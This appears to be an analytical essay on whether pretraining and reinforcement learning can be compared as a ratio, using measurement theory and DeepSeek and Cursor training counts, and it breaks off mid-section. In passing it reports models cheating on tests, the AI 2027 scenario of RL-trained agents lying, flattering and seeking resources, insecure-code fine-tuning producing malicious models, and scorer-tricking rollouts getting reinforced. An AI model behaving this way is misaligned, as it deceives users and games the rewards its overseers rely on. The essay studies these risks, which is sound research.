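# Can pretraining and reinforcement learning be compared as a ratio?

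## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the argument from their ratio

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to give a probability to each token that could come next. Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* that text is generated by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it, and running the network again. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts.

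Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and train the network to predict the next token in a large, mostly human-written corpus. This produces a base model. They then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

In pretraining, a network learns to predict what people write, so it has to pick up the concepts, values and characters that fill their writing. Reinforcement learning (RL) then reinforces whatever raises a score, humanlike or not. How a finished model behaves therefore depends partly on how much of what it learned from text survives RL. Some people argue that because pretraining has been much larger than RL, the humanlike part should still dominate. Others expect RL to grow relative to pretraining until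 the humanlike part no longer does.

### Pretraining

Pretraining lowers a single number, the average next-token prediction loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, D for the corpus, x for a document of T tokens, and the p term for the probability the network gave to the token that came next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an untrained network gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100,000, so its loss is about 11.5 per token in natural logarithms. If it learns to give the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token drops to 0.69. The training program uses the predictions for every token in the batch to calculate which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, makes a small change in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

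Such a simple target teaches a network a great deal because predicting text well is hard. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which nobody can continue reliably without some grasp of multiplication. In another example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue that story well, a network needs some model of what David wants and what he is hiding. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compare a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters, which they call personas.

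These humanlike concepts, values and characters are the human prior, the starting point for RL. The prior is broad, so a network that can continue a kind doctor's letters can also continue a swindler's, and the loss above does not favour the doctor.

### Reinforcement learning

RL starts from the weights that pretraining left behind. The model receives a prompt q, say a mathematics problem, and writes a rollout y, one complete output. A scorer assigns it a reward R. Training raises the average reward:

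$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim P,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(q, y)\big], \qquad \text{starting from } \theta = \theta_{\text{base}}$$

P is the collection of prompts. The important difference is that the model writes y, whereas in pretraining the document x comes from the corpus.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a problem, and one earns a reward of 1 while nine earn 0. A typical algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward of 0.1, so the success is 0.9 above average and each failure is 0.1 below. The update then raises the probability of every token in the successful rollout in proportion to 0.9 and slightly lowers the probability of the tokens in the failures. Raising the probability of the successful tokens is close to pretraining on that rollout as one more document, so the two processes use much of the same machinery on different text.

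If all ten attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. RL needs a starting point that succeeds at least occasionally, but a language model with random weights would emit random tokens. In some other settings, RL can start from random weights. Marks and colleagues cite Silver and colleagues (2017), whose randomly initialized networks reached superhuman play at chess, shogi and Go with no human games to copy. In such games, one of two very weak players will sometimes win, so the networks have a signal to learn from at the start.

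Scorers for language models come in two main kinds. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The primer on PyTorch, a machine learning library, describes two purposes that roughly match this division: teaching models to answer in ways people like, and teaching them to reason.

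Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates curated examples of good answers, is hard to assign to either side of the ratio. It has the same objective as pretraining but happens afterwards, and the term "post-training" covers both it and RL. Some people who compare the two influences count it with pretraining because it is imitation, while others count it with RL because it comes later. If one company fine-tunes its model on reasoning that another company's model acquired through RL, the method is imitation but the content comes from RL. Two people can therefore quote different ratios for the same model without disagreeing about any fact.

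### The ratio argument and its reverse

With the two processes defined, the ratio argument has three premises.

1. Some quantity measures both pretraining and RL.
2. In that quantity, RL's amount is small beside pretraining's.
3. Each process's share of the quantity tracks its share of influence on the model's values.

The conclusion is that the human prior still determines most of what the model does after RL. Retention here means the degree to which it does so.

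The common quantity could be, for example, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the number of update steps, bits of information, or the distance that training moves the model. If Q_pre and Q_RL are the amounts for pretraining and RL, then RL's share is s = Q_RL / (Q_pre + Q_RL). Under premise 2, s is close to zero.

Premise 2 can be illustrated with a comparison that the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in 2016. He compared machine learning to a cake, in which learning by prediction is the cake, supervised learning the icing, and RL the cherry. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* applies the image to language models and notes that RL may now be more than a cherry in compute for models trained to act as agents. A small share of the compute doesn't imply a small effect on the model, though the image encourages that inference, just as a cherry's share of a cake's calories doesn't determine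 its share of the taste.

Premise 3 addresses that gap, and it has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, influence is roughly proportional to s, so if RL supplies 2% of the quantity, it supplies about 2% of whatever shapes the model's values. On the weak reading, influence rises with s, but at an unknown rate. High retention follows only from the strong reading, because on the weak one RL's influence could already be 60% when s is 2%.

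The reverse form keeps premises 1 and 3 and replaces premise 2 with a forecast that s will grow, because developers are scaling RL faster than pretraining. It concludes that the human prior will erode as s passes one half. The weak reading supports the claim that more RL leaves less of the prior, but it does not show that it matters when RL overtakes pretraining. That point matters only if shares of the quantity are also shares of influence. Optimists about today's models and pessimists about later ones can therefore both be relying on premise 3 and otherwise disagree about very little.

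### The imitation thesis

The most detailed argument that RL's share is small concerns capabilities. Its defenders hold that language models get their abilities mostly from imitation (pretraining and supervised fine-tuning), even now that RL takes a substantial part of training compute. They accept that RL matters in practice, because it can turn a model that solves a task once in a thousand tries into one that solves it nine times in ten, which is reliable enough for a product. But they argue that imitation makes the far larger improvement, from random tokens to one success in a thousand.

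Several observations support the view that RL has not fundamentally changed the pretrained model. RL conveys much less information than pretraining per unit of compute, though which information matters is in dispute. Developers also keep paying for expert-written reasoning for models to imitate, which they would be unlikely to do if RL had made it redundant. The chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, is further evidence. It is readable because the model learned to imitate human text. RL mostly rewards the final answer, so it does little to keep the reasoning readable, and with enough RL one would expect the reasoning to drift towards private shorthand or gibberish. The reasoning of current models can be odd, but it clearly derives from human prose.

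I find this last argument useful but limited in reach.

The readable-reasoning argument has a limit, because a model could change a good deal in how it chooses its next step while still using the same vocabulary. A mathematician with a new idea, for example, still writes it down in ordinary words and symbols. Defenders can fairly reply that a student who goes from her first number theory class to research-level work ends up writing notes that would baffle her younger self, even when the words are plain. If RL had changed language models that much, people would have noticed. Readable reasoning is therefore decent evidence against a total transformation but weak evidence against a modest shift in dispositions, which may be enough to change a model's values.

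The defenders use a rule of thumb to infer values from abilities. Abilities learned through RL come with ruthless pursuit of the score, whatever the score is, while abilities learned through imitation come with the human range of behaviour, including its faults. Since current models owe most of their abilities to imitation, they should be mostly humanlike with some score-chasing, and the defenders interpret the record so far that way. This is premise 3 with ability as the common quantity.

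The defenders acknowledge that they don't know how fast RL dilutes the humanlike part. They also concede that if RL's contribution is so small, yet models already cheat on tests in recognisably RL-like ways, then a small share of RL has a visible influence. This is a bad sign for models with more RL, and it damages the ratio argument because it is evidence against the strong reading of premise 3.

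### *AI 2027* and the reverse form

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known story of RL wearing down the human prior. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company and its models, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. In the scenario, pretraining produces a harmless model with flexible circuitry for simulating authors. Alignment training initially works, fixing the inputs to that circuitry so that the model always simulates a helpful, harmless and honest assistant.

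Next, agency training, which is RL on long and difficult tasks, changes the assistant's identity in several ways. It can change the meaning of a concept, so that a convenient falsehood no longer counts as dishonest. It can change the trade-offs, so that lying becomes acceptable when a task requires it. It can also turn means into ends. The model at first gathers resources and flatters people in order to be a better assistant, but reasoning about that purpose takes effort, so the model stops doing it and keeps the habit. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and undergoes far more of this training, until the original identity is unrecognizable.

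*AI 2027* only partly supports the common reading that this happens because RL overtakes pretraining in compute. It does predict that post-training will become a larger fraction of the whole, and its *Compute Forecast* projects a shift of compute from pretraining to post-training and synthetic data. But its account of how the identity decays doesn't mention a point where RL overtakes pretraining. Agent-3 and Agent-4 share the same pretraining setup and differ in their post-training, which becomes larger and better at the same time, with new environments and with algorithms that generalize further.

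AI 2027 gives a different proportion as the cause. Most of Agent-4's training rewards success at tasks, a small portion aims at honesty, and outside a narrow checkable domain the graders can't tell honest claims from claims that merely look honest. The imbalance is within post-training, between what it rewards and what it can verify. Doubling the pretraining and changing nothing else would not obviously stop this mechanism. AI 2027 labels all of this best-guess speculation and notes that the literature contains no consensus on the goals such systems would acquire, so the scenario is a clear statement of a hypothesis, with no evidential weight beyond the reasons it gives.

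### Personas under heavier training

Marks and colleagues never state a ratio, but part of their reasoning resembles the argument from one. According to their model, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which answers users. A shorter account for general readers, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, adds that the refinements stay roughly within the space of existing personas and don't fundamentally change the Assistant's nature. If that is right, retention is high in one important sense, because the Assistant, whatever it turns out to be like, is a character the base model could already play.

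They give two reasons for expecting this. One is that post-training mostly elicits what a model can already do. The less a model learns during RL, the more of its computation it inherits from the base model, and the better the base model's personas should explain it. This is a ratio argument in which the quantity being compared is new learning. They call the claim about elicitation very poorly understood and cite results on both sides. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data. Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small pretrained models appeared to have gained abilities from scratch after fine-tuning on difficult chess puzzles.

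Their other reason is that pretraining builds machinery for simulating agents who pursue goals, and adapting it is easier than building a second set, much as evolution reshaped the same forelimb bones for different animals. This reason depends on whether a humanlike character could plausibly do what the training rewards, and hardly at all on the amounts of pretraining and RL. A huge amount of RL on office work might leave the machinery in place, while a smaller amount on raw genomic data, or on running hundreds of factories at once, might not.

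Marks and colleagues expect far larger post-training to make models less similar to their base and to leave room for goals that belong to no persona. They think this may weaken the elicitation argument, and they are unsure about reuse. Post-training scaled up substantially during 2025, and they did not find their model becoming a worse guide to how AI assistants behave. They work closely with such systems, but they present this as intuition rather than measurement. It is weak evidence against the idea that the prior fades in step with RL's growing share, and it can't rule out a slow fade or a sharp one at a larger scale.

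They raise a further complication themselves, which is that text about earlier chatbots now enters the pretraining corpus, where later models can build on it. The Assistant could keep resembling a character from pretraining while that character becomes steadily less like a person.

### Influence on capabilities and influence on values

Much of the evidence above concerns what models can do, but the conclusion people want concerns what models will choose to do. Training can change either one without much changing the other. RLHF turned base models, which merely continue text, into polite assistants that refuse dangerous requests, yet the conventional view is that it added nothing to their abilities and may have weakened some of them. A comparison based only on capabilities would therefore count RLHF's contribution as about zero. Conversely, a model that learns chess tactics from scratch gains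 a real ability, and there is no obvious reason why its honesty should change.

The persona account includes a mechanism that would make a model's values especially easy to change. On one strict version, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning acts like evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a hostile programmer is ten times as likely as a careful one to write a certain kind of insecure code. Three independent examples would then multiply the odds in favour of "hostile" by a thousand. The model has learned no new skill, and the amount of training is tiny compared with the pretraining corpus, but the model may now answer as a different character. Experiments in which training on insecure code made models broadly malicious fit this picture.

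The finding that RL teaches little therefore shows less than it seems to. It suggests that the repertoire of characters from pretraining survives, but not which of them RL has brought forward, and some of them are villains. When Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 continue a sentence about concealing its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, which is what runaway machines typically want in cautionary tales about AI. They think it extremely implausible that any part of post-training encouraged that goal. The likelier source is the human prior, which in this case survived RL.

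## What two quantities must share to form a meaningful ratio

People often make the ratio argument without naming the common quantity it depends on. In the comments on the essay *Varieties of Doom*, a reader summarized its view that AI built with current techniques would be fairly similar to us, partly because pretraining is a large fraction of training. That fraction could be measured in arithmetic, text, money or calendar time, and one model could have a different fraction for each. The fraction is meaningful only if the chosen quantity meets certain conditions.

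### Kind, unit, zero and sum

Euclid's *Elements* defines a ratio as a relation of size between two magnitudes of the same kind (Book V, Definition 3). A line can have a ratio to another line, but not to an area. Definition 4 adds that enough copies of either magnitude must exceed the other. Enough inches will exceed a mile, but no number of lines will fill a square. By this standard, the FLOPs (arithmetic operations) used in RL have a ratio to the FLOPs used in pretraining, but the reward points a model earns in RL have no ratio to the words it read in pretraining.

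Being of one kind is not quite enough, as temperature shows. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how one can change the numbers without losing what they represent. On a ratio scale, such as length, the only permitted change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in going from inches to feet. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, one can also add a constant. The difference decides whether ratios survive:

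$$\frac{a x_1}{a x_2} = \frac{x_1}{x_2}, \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{a x_1 + b}{a x_2 + b} \neq \frac{x_1}{x_2} \quad \text{if } b \neq 0 \text{ and } x_1 \neq x_2$$

Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as warm as ten. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. On the Kelvin scale, which starts from a true zero, they are about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.035. The factor of two appears only because Celsius puts zero at the freezing point of water. Ratios of differences don't depend on where zero is, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the step from 10 to 15 on all three scales.

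Chess ratings, like Celsius temperatures, have an arbitrary zero, so they can't show what fraction of a model's ability came from RL. Suppose a base model has a rating of 1,000 and RL raises it to 1,500, so that RL accounts for a third of the final rating. Ratings fix only the differences between players, so the rating body could add 1,000 points to everyone's rating, and RL would then account for a fifth.

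Comparing gains doesn't fix the ratio, because RL's share of the total gain then depends on how badly a network with random weights plays chess. In the usual rating formula, every factor of ten in the odds of winning is worth 400 points. If the random network would beat the base model once in 10⁵⁰ games, pretraining added 20,000 points and RL's share is 2.4%. If it would win once in 10¹⁰⁰ games, RL's share is 1.2%, even though RL added the same number of points in both cases.

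The last condition is that the amounts add. Lengths do, because two rods laid end to end are as long as the sum of their lengths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains that early theorists treated this kind of joining as the hallmark of measurement. Stevens thought they overemphasized it, and he had a good counterexample in density, which is on a ratio scale but doesn't add. Mercury is about 13.6 times as dense as water in any unit. But pouring the two into one jar doesn't give a density 14.6 times that of water, so it makes no sense to say that mercury has 93% of the total density.

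Stevens is right about ratios, but the ratio argument usually relies on a share. If r is the ratio Q_RL / Q_pre, then RL's share is s = r / (1 + r). This formula can be computed for densities too, but the result is a share only if the two quantities make up a whole. FLOPs meet this condition because those used in pretraining and in RL sum to the total compute.

Both terms must also use the same unit, and the unit must mean the same thing in each. Converting FLOPs to billions of FLOPs divides both terms by a billion and leaves r unchanged. But suppose someone counts pretraining in documents and RL in rollouts, and gets 10 billion documents and 10 million rollouts, a ratio of a thousand to one. If the data team had stored each document as ten separate pages, the ratio would have been ten thousand to one for the same text and training.

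### What "incommensurable" could mean here

People who distrust the comparison sometimes call pretraining and RL incommensurable. The word literally means "lacking a common measure", but people now use it in several senses, which have quite different consequences for a ratio.

In Greek geometry, two lengths are incommensurable if no length fits a whole number of times into both, as with the diagonal and side of a square. Lengths that are incommensurable in this sense can still have a ratio. The ratio of the diagonal to the side is the square root of 2, and Euclid's definition of ratio was broad enough to allow it. Two counts of the same unit, such as FLOPs or tokens, are always commensurable, because the unit fits a whole number of times into both.

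In 1962, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn borrowed the word "incommensurable" to describe successive scientific theories that lack shared concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* gives the example of "planet", which included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's. Kuhn maintained that such theories can still be compared. His sense of the word hardly applies to language models, because engineers describe pretraining and RL in the same vocabulary of weights, tokens, probabilities and updates.

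Philosophers of value apply the word "incommensurable" to goods such as pleasure and fairness. Chang recommends calling two values incommensurable if no unit measures both, so we can't say that the fairness of a progressive tax is worth three times the pleasure of a slice of blueberry pie. We can still rank such values without a unit. Other philosophers use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reserves it for pairs in which neither option is better, nor are they equally good, so no single scale ranks them. Its main example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. But if they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be.

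Chang's sense is the one that fits pretraining and RL, because we have no agreed unit for influence on a model's values. The lack of a unit doesn't rule out a ranking. For example, the essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues that pretraining is safer than RL, which requires no unit.

The encyclopedia's entry on values notes that people compare things with respect to something. The two careers may be incommensurable with respect to a sense of purpose even though one clearly offers more financial security. Similarly, pretraining and RL are commensurable with respect to arithmetic and possibly incommensurable with respect to influence on values. A claim that they are incommensurable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies in what respect.

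### Equal ratios must mean equal retention

A ratio can meet every condition so far and still be useless for the argument, which uses a ratio of one quantity, such as compute, to draw a conclusion about another, such as retention. Such a step needs proof. In Book VI, Euclid proves that triangles of the same height have areas in the ratio of their bases, so twice the base gives twice the area. This holds only because the heights are equal. If one triangle has twice the base and half the height of another, their areas are equal.

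For training, the corresponding claim is that retention, which I'll write as ρ, depends on the two amounts only through their ratio:

$$\rho(Q_{\text{pre}}, Q_{\text{RL}}) = f\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{RL}}}{Q_{\text{pre}}}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho(k\,Q_{\text{pre}},\, k\,Q_{\text{RL}}) = \rho(Q_{\text{pre}}, Q_{\text{RL}})$$

This means that two training histories with the same ratio must retain the prior equally. Because f can have any shape, this condition is weaker than the strong reading of premise 3, which makes influence proportional to RL's share, but it is still demanding. Suppose one model has 10²³ FLOPs of pretraining and 10²² of RL, and another has 10²⁶ and 10²⁵. Both have a ratio of ten to one. If the larger model retains less of the prior, perhaps because a thousand times more RL gave it the chance to find strategies that no human character would use, then the ratio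 is the wrong variable, even though RL matters a great deal.

Two models can also have the same ratio of pretraining to RL compute but differ in what the RL rewarded. Suppose two companies start from the same base model and spend the same compute on RL, but one rewards answers that people like and the other rewards only programs that pass their tests. If one of the resulting models keeps more of the human prior, the ratio can't explain the difference.

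Two runs of the same recipe will differ a little by chance, so it would be unfair to require models with equal ratios to match exactly in retention. A reasonable standard is that they should differ much less than models with very different ratios do. A defender of the ratio can also legitimately hold the RL recipe fixed, much as Euclid fixes the height. But the conclusion then covers only that recipe, and anyone forecasting future models from it has to assume that developers won't change the recipe.

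This standard requires some way to measure retention, and Stevens's classification applies to that measure too. To say that more RL leaves less of the prior, we only need to rank models by retention. To compare gaps in retention, we need an interval scale or something close to one. The strong reading needs a ratio scale for influence.

Such a scale would be hard to build. A British committee had debated for seven years whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. In his reply, Stevens classed scales of personality traits as only ordinal. He thought loudness did reach a ratio scale, because listeners could judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones. It isn't obvious that judges could say when one model's values are twice as humanlike as another's. Researchers could count how often, in a hundred situations, a model acts as a decent person would, and a count of 80 would be twice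 a count of 40. But a different hundred situations would give different counts and probably a different ratio.

### Three objections that people run together

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both use arithmetic operations, which can be counted in FLOPs. This refutes the objection that no common quantity exists. That objection is the most sweeping and the hardest to establish, because every candidate would have to be undefined for one of the two stages or lack a zero or a unit. A critic could reasonably argue instead that no common quantity *matters* for values, but this accepts that one exists, and the question is then whether it tracks retention.

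One objection to the ratio is that pretraining and RL can be measured in several quantities, and these disagree. For the objection to work, the quantities must put models in a different order. Different numbers alone aren't enough: a ball with twice the diameter of another has eight times its volume, but each number determines the other. Suppose that model A has had relatively more RL than model B in FLOPs, but relatively less in tokens. Retention then can't fall steadily with both ratios, so at least one of them is the wrong guide. Defenders of the ratio argument can answer this objection if they can pick one quantity and give a reason for the choice other than that it leads to the conclusion they wanted.

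**A common quantity exists but does not track retention.** Training histories with the same ratio but clearly different retention would establish this, ideally if they started from the same base model so that little else varied. This is the most limited objection, because the ratio remains well formed and may be fine for other purposes. It still defeats the argument, since the conclusion about values no longer follows.

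Some people on AI forums object that RL is not the same kind of thing as pretraining. This sounds like Euclid's condition, but they are objecting that the common quantity doesn't track retention, not that no common quantity exists. Their reasons are that RL trains a model on its own randomly sampled outputs, reinforces its own tendencies, and is more likely to get stuck in a local maximum, meaning a strategy that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists further away. These reasons are all about what a unit of RL does to a model, not whether the unit exists. People who give them also cite RL's rising fraction of compute as a cause for concern, which they could hardly do if they thought the fraction was meaningless.

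The objection needs another step to show that retention isn't a function of the ratio. If each FLOP of RL had ten times the effect of a FLOP of pretraining, retention could still be a function of the ratio, only a steeper one. It would not be if the same amount of RL had different effects on different occasions, and self-reinforcement is a good reason to expect that. Two runs could start from the same base model with identical budgets. In the first, an early rollout happens to trick the scorer, and training makes that trick more likely, so it appears more often in later rollouts and earns more reward. In the second, an honest solution happens to earn reward first. The ratios are the same, but the two models may end up with rather different characters. How often this happens and how large the difference is are still open empirical questions.

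### Ratios of unlike things

A good objection to requiring a common quantity is that we use ratios of unlike things every day. Price per kilogram divides money by weight, speed divides distance by time, and density divides mass by volume. Euclid had no such ratios, and mathematicians took centuries to accept them, but they are now standard. If potatoes cost 2 euros per kilogram, we can calculate the cost of 5 kilograms and compare prices between shops. So why not divide the number of RL rollouts by the billions of tokens in pretraining, without looking for a common quantity?

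The reply is correct about predicting retention. The test requires equal ratios to mean equal retention, but it doesn't require the two quantities to be of the same kind. If models with the same number of rollouts per billion tokens reliably kept the same amount of the prior, that number would predict retention well.

A ratio with mixed units couldn't support the claim that RL is small beside pretraining. A price of 2 euros per kilogram doesn't mean that there is twice as much money as potato, and the same price is 0.002 euros per gram. Because the value depends on the units, a ratio of one doesn't mark the point where RL overtakes pretraining, so the forecast that the human prior gives way at that point is undefined. Interpreting the ratio would require measuring retention in real models at different values.

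Even a ratio of like quantities may have to be justified in this way. Doctors prescribe many drugs in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which is a mass divided by a mass and so meets Euclid's requirement. Fifteen milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram is an ordinary dose for a child, but the same dose of cyanide would be fatal. Both doses are 0.0015% of body weight, so that figure alone can't show which is safe. The ratio is useful because people of different sizes respond roughly alike to the same dose per kilogram of a given drug, which doctors know from trials.

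Whether the ratio of RL to pretraining is meaningful depends on its use. A company planning its budget can divide the cost of one by the cost of the other without further evidence. Predicting a model's values from that ratio requires knowing either that all RL has the same kind of effect or which kind of RL was used.

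## Compute, tokens and optimizer steps as the common quantity

Compute, the amount of arithmetic done in training, is the obvious candidate for the common quantity, because both stages consist of arithmetic. Both also involve tokens, optimizer steps (single updates of the weights) and scored outputs, which anyone with the training records can count. The choice of measure matters because the ratios can differ greatly for the same model. For one model with unusually good records, the ratio of pretraining to RL ranges from about 23 to 1 in optimizer steps to nearly 3 million to 1 in scored tokens.

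### One model, six ratios

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published most of the counts needed. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers the pretraining of a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RL to that base model. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning, so we don't have to decide which side of the ratio it belongs on. Newer models have had far more RL, but the arithmetic is the same.

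Even here, pretraining and RL aren't fully separate. DeepSeek noticed that some web pages in its pretraining corpus contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so a little of the text presumed to be human came from models trained with RL.

Pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. The batch size grew over roughly the first 3% of the corpus to 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 63 million tokens. At that size, the corpus takes about 235,000 optimizer steps, and the smaller early batches add at most 30,000 more.

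RL took 10,400 steps. At each one, the model trained on 512 outputs, made up of 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, which gives 5.3 million scored outputs in total. The run occupied 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek didn't publish a token total, but it capped the length of an output at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the total can't exceed

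$$8{,}200 \times 512 \times 32{,}768 \;+\; 2{,}200 \times 512 \times 65{,}536 \;\approx\; 2.1 \times 10^{11}.$$

Most outputs were presumably well under the cap. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total was 27 billion.

A common rule of thumb for converting tokens to FLOPs is 2 FLOPs per token for each active weight to make a prediction, and another 4 to compute how to change the weights. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion weights for each token, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. In RL, the model first generates a token (2 FLOPs per active weight). Then a reference model, a recent copy that the model is penalized for straying from, computes its own probability for that token (another 2). Finally, the model trains on the token (6). At 10 FLOPs per active weight for each token, RL took at most 7.8 × 10²² FLOPs.

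| Common quantity | Pretraining | RL | Pretraining ÷ RL | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer steps | about 235,000 | 10,400 | about 23 | 4.2% |
| GPU-hours | 2,664,000 | 101,000 | 26 | 3.7% |
| FLOPs (estimate) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | at most 7.8 × 10²² | at least 42 | at most 2.3% |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | at most 0.21 trillion | at least 70 | at most 1.4% |
| Scored outputs, one per pretraining sequence | 3.6 billion | 5.3 million | 680 | 0.15% |
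| Scored outputs, one per pretraining token | 14.8 trillion | 5.3 million | 2.8 million | 0.00004% |

The largest ratio is about 120,000 times the smallest. RL can be 4% of R1-Zero's training or less than a millionth of it, depending on which ratio is used. The last two rows differ only in what counts as an output on the pretraining side, and that choice changes the ratio by a factor of 4,096.

RL's share of compute is larger in GPU-hours than in FLOPs because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle, while pretraining processes whole sequences at once. DeepSeek's pretraining used 0.18 GPU-hours per million tokens. Its RL used at least 0.48 if every output reached the length cap, and about 3.8 if outputs averaged 5,000 tokens.

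RL had a large effect for its size, whichever row is used. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became harder to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. We can infer little about the model's values from these changes in ability and style, but they rule out the strong reading of premise 3 for abilities, because if influence were proportional to the share of scored tokens, the effect of RL would have been too small to detect.

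### Compute shares that developers report

Some developers now report shares far above R1-Zero's 3.7%. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), post-training then used more compute than the pretraining of the base model, so it was more than half of the total. However, Cursor gave no counts, and post-training can include more than RL.

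If nearly all of that post-training was RL, then Composer 1's RL used at least about 5% as much compute as its pretraining, and a few months later RL on the same base model used more compute than pretraining. These two models would be very useful for studying retention, but Cursor reports only that coding ability kept improving.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives a higher number, saying that 85% of that model's compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This figure combines RL with other training, so it is only an upper limit on RL's share. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the previous version from the same Kimi checkpoint by continuing pretraining on a large, mostly code corpus, then doing a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then RL. Continued pretraining uses the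 same next-token loss as ordinary pretraining, so it belongs on the pretraining side of the ratio. Cursor hasn't published the split for Composer 2.5. If the additional compute was divided evenly between RL and other training, RL had 42.5% of the total, and Kimi's original pretraining and Cursor's continued pretraining together had most of the rest. RL had over half of the total only if it took more than about 59% of the additional compute.

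The remaining 15% is presumably what Moonshot spent. Cursor didn't run that training, so the figure may itself be an estimate.

xAI made a similar claim when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. It showed a chart in which RL compute was about as large as pretraining compute. A chart is thin evidence without counts behind it. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI included the compute for generating rollouts, for scoring them, or for experiments that it later abandoned. The claim is plausible, and the Cursor figures make it more so, but nobody could recompute it in another quantity.

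The choice of quantity matters for the forecast that the human prior gives way once RL overtakes pretraining. If DeepSeek had run R1-Zero's RL 26 times longer with nothing else changed, RL would have reached parity in GPU-hours and overtaken pretraining in steps. Pretraining would still have led by at least 2.7 to 1 in tokens and about 100,000 to 1 in scored tokens. So RL overtakes pretraining at different points depending on the quantity, and some of those points are far beyond what any developer could afford.

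### Why a step is not a unit

Steps give RL its largest share in the table, but a step isn't a fixed amount of anything. In its simplest form, one step changes the weights θ like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat g_t, \qquad \hat g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here g is the gradient from one example, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases the loss fastest. B is the number of examples in the batch, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move.

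DeepSeek's learning rate peaked at 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining, while R1-Zero's was 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 73 times lower. Adam, the optimizer that most developers use, rescales gradients so that a weight typically moves by no more than about η in a step. If each step counts in proportion to its learning rate, the ratio of 23 to 1 becomes more than 1,000 to 1, even after allowing for the lower rates late in pretraining. (This still isn't the distance the weights travelled, because steps in opposite directions cancel.)

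The number of optimizer steps also depends on batch size. A batch is a random sample, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the batch size. Within limits, a developer can take many small, noisy steps or fewer large, reliable ones and end up with a similar model. DeepSeek began pretraining with 3,072 sequences per batch. If it had kept that size throughout, the same text would have taken 1.2 million steps instead of 235,000, and the ratio of pretraining steps to RL steps would have been 113 to 1. That fivefold increase would not mean that the human prior was five times as strong.

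This problem also arises in RL, where one could reasonably count either optimizer steps or rounds of generated outputs. R1-Zero generated outputs in rounds of 8,192 and split each round into 16 batches, so its 10,400 steps came from only 650 rounds.

How much an RL step changes a model also depends on how the developer converts rewards into weights, and developers do this differently. Take a group of 16 attempts with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, as is usual, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. A lone success among 15 failures gets a weight of 3.9, while a success in a group that is half right gets 1.0. Cursor's researchers dropped the division for Composer 2 because it magnifies tiny differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Without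 the division, the two weights are 0.94 and 0.5. The rare success therefore counts for about four times as much as the routine one with the division, and about twice as much without it. A model trained with the division will pick up unusual strategies, good or bad, in fewer steps.

### Counting scored events

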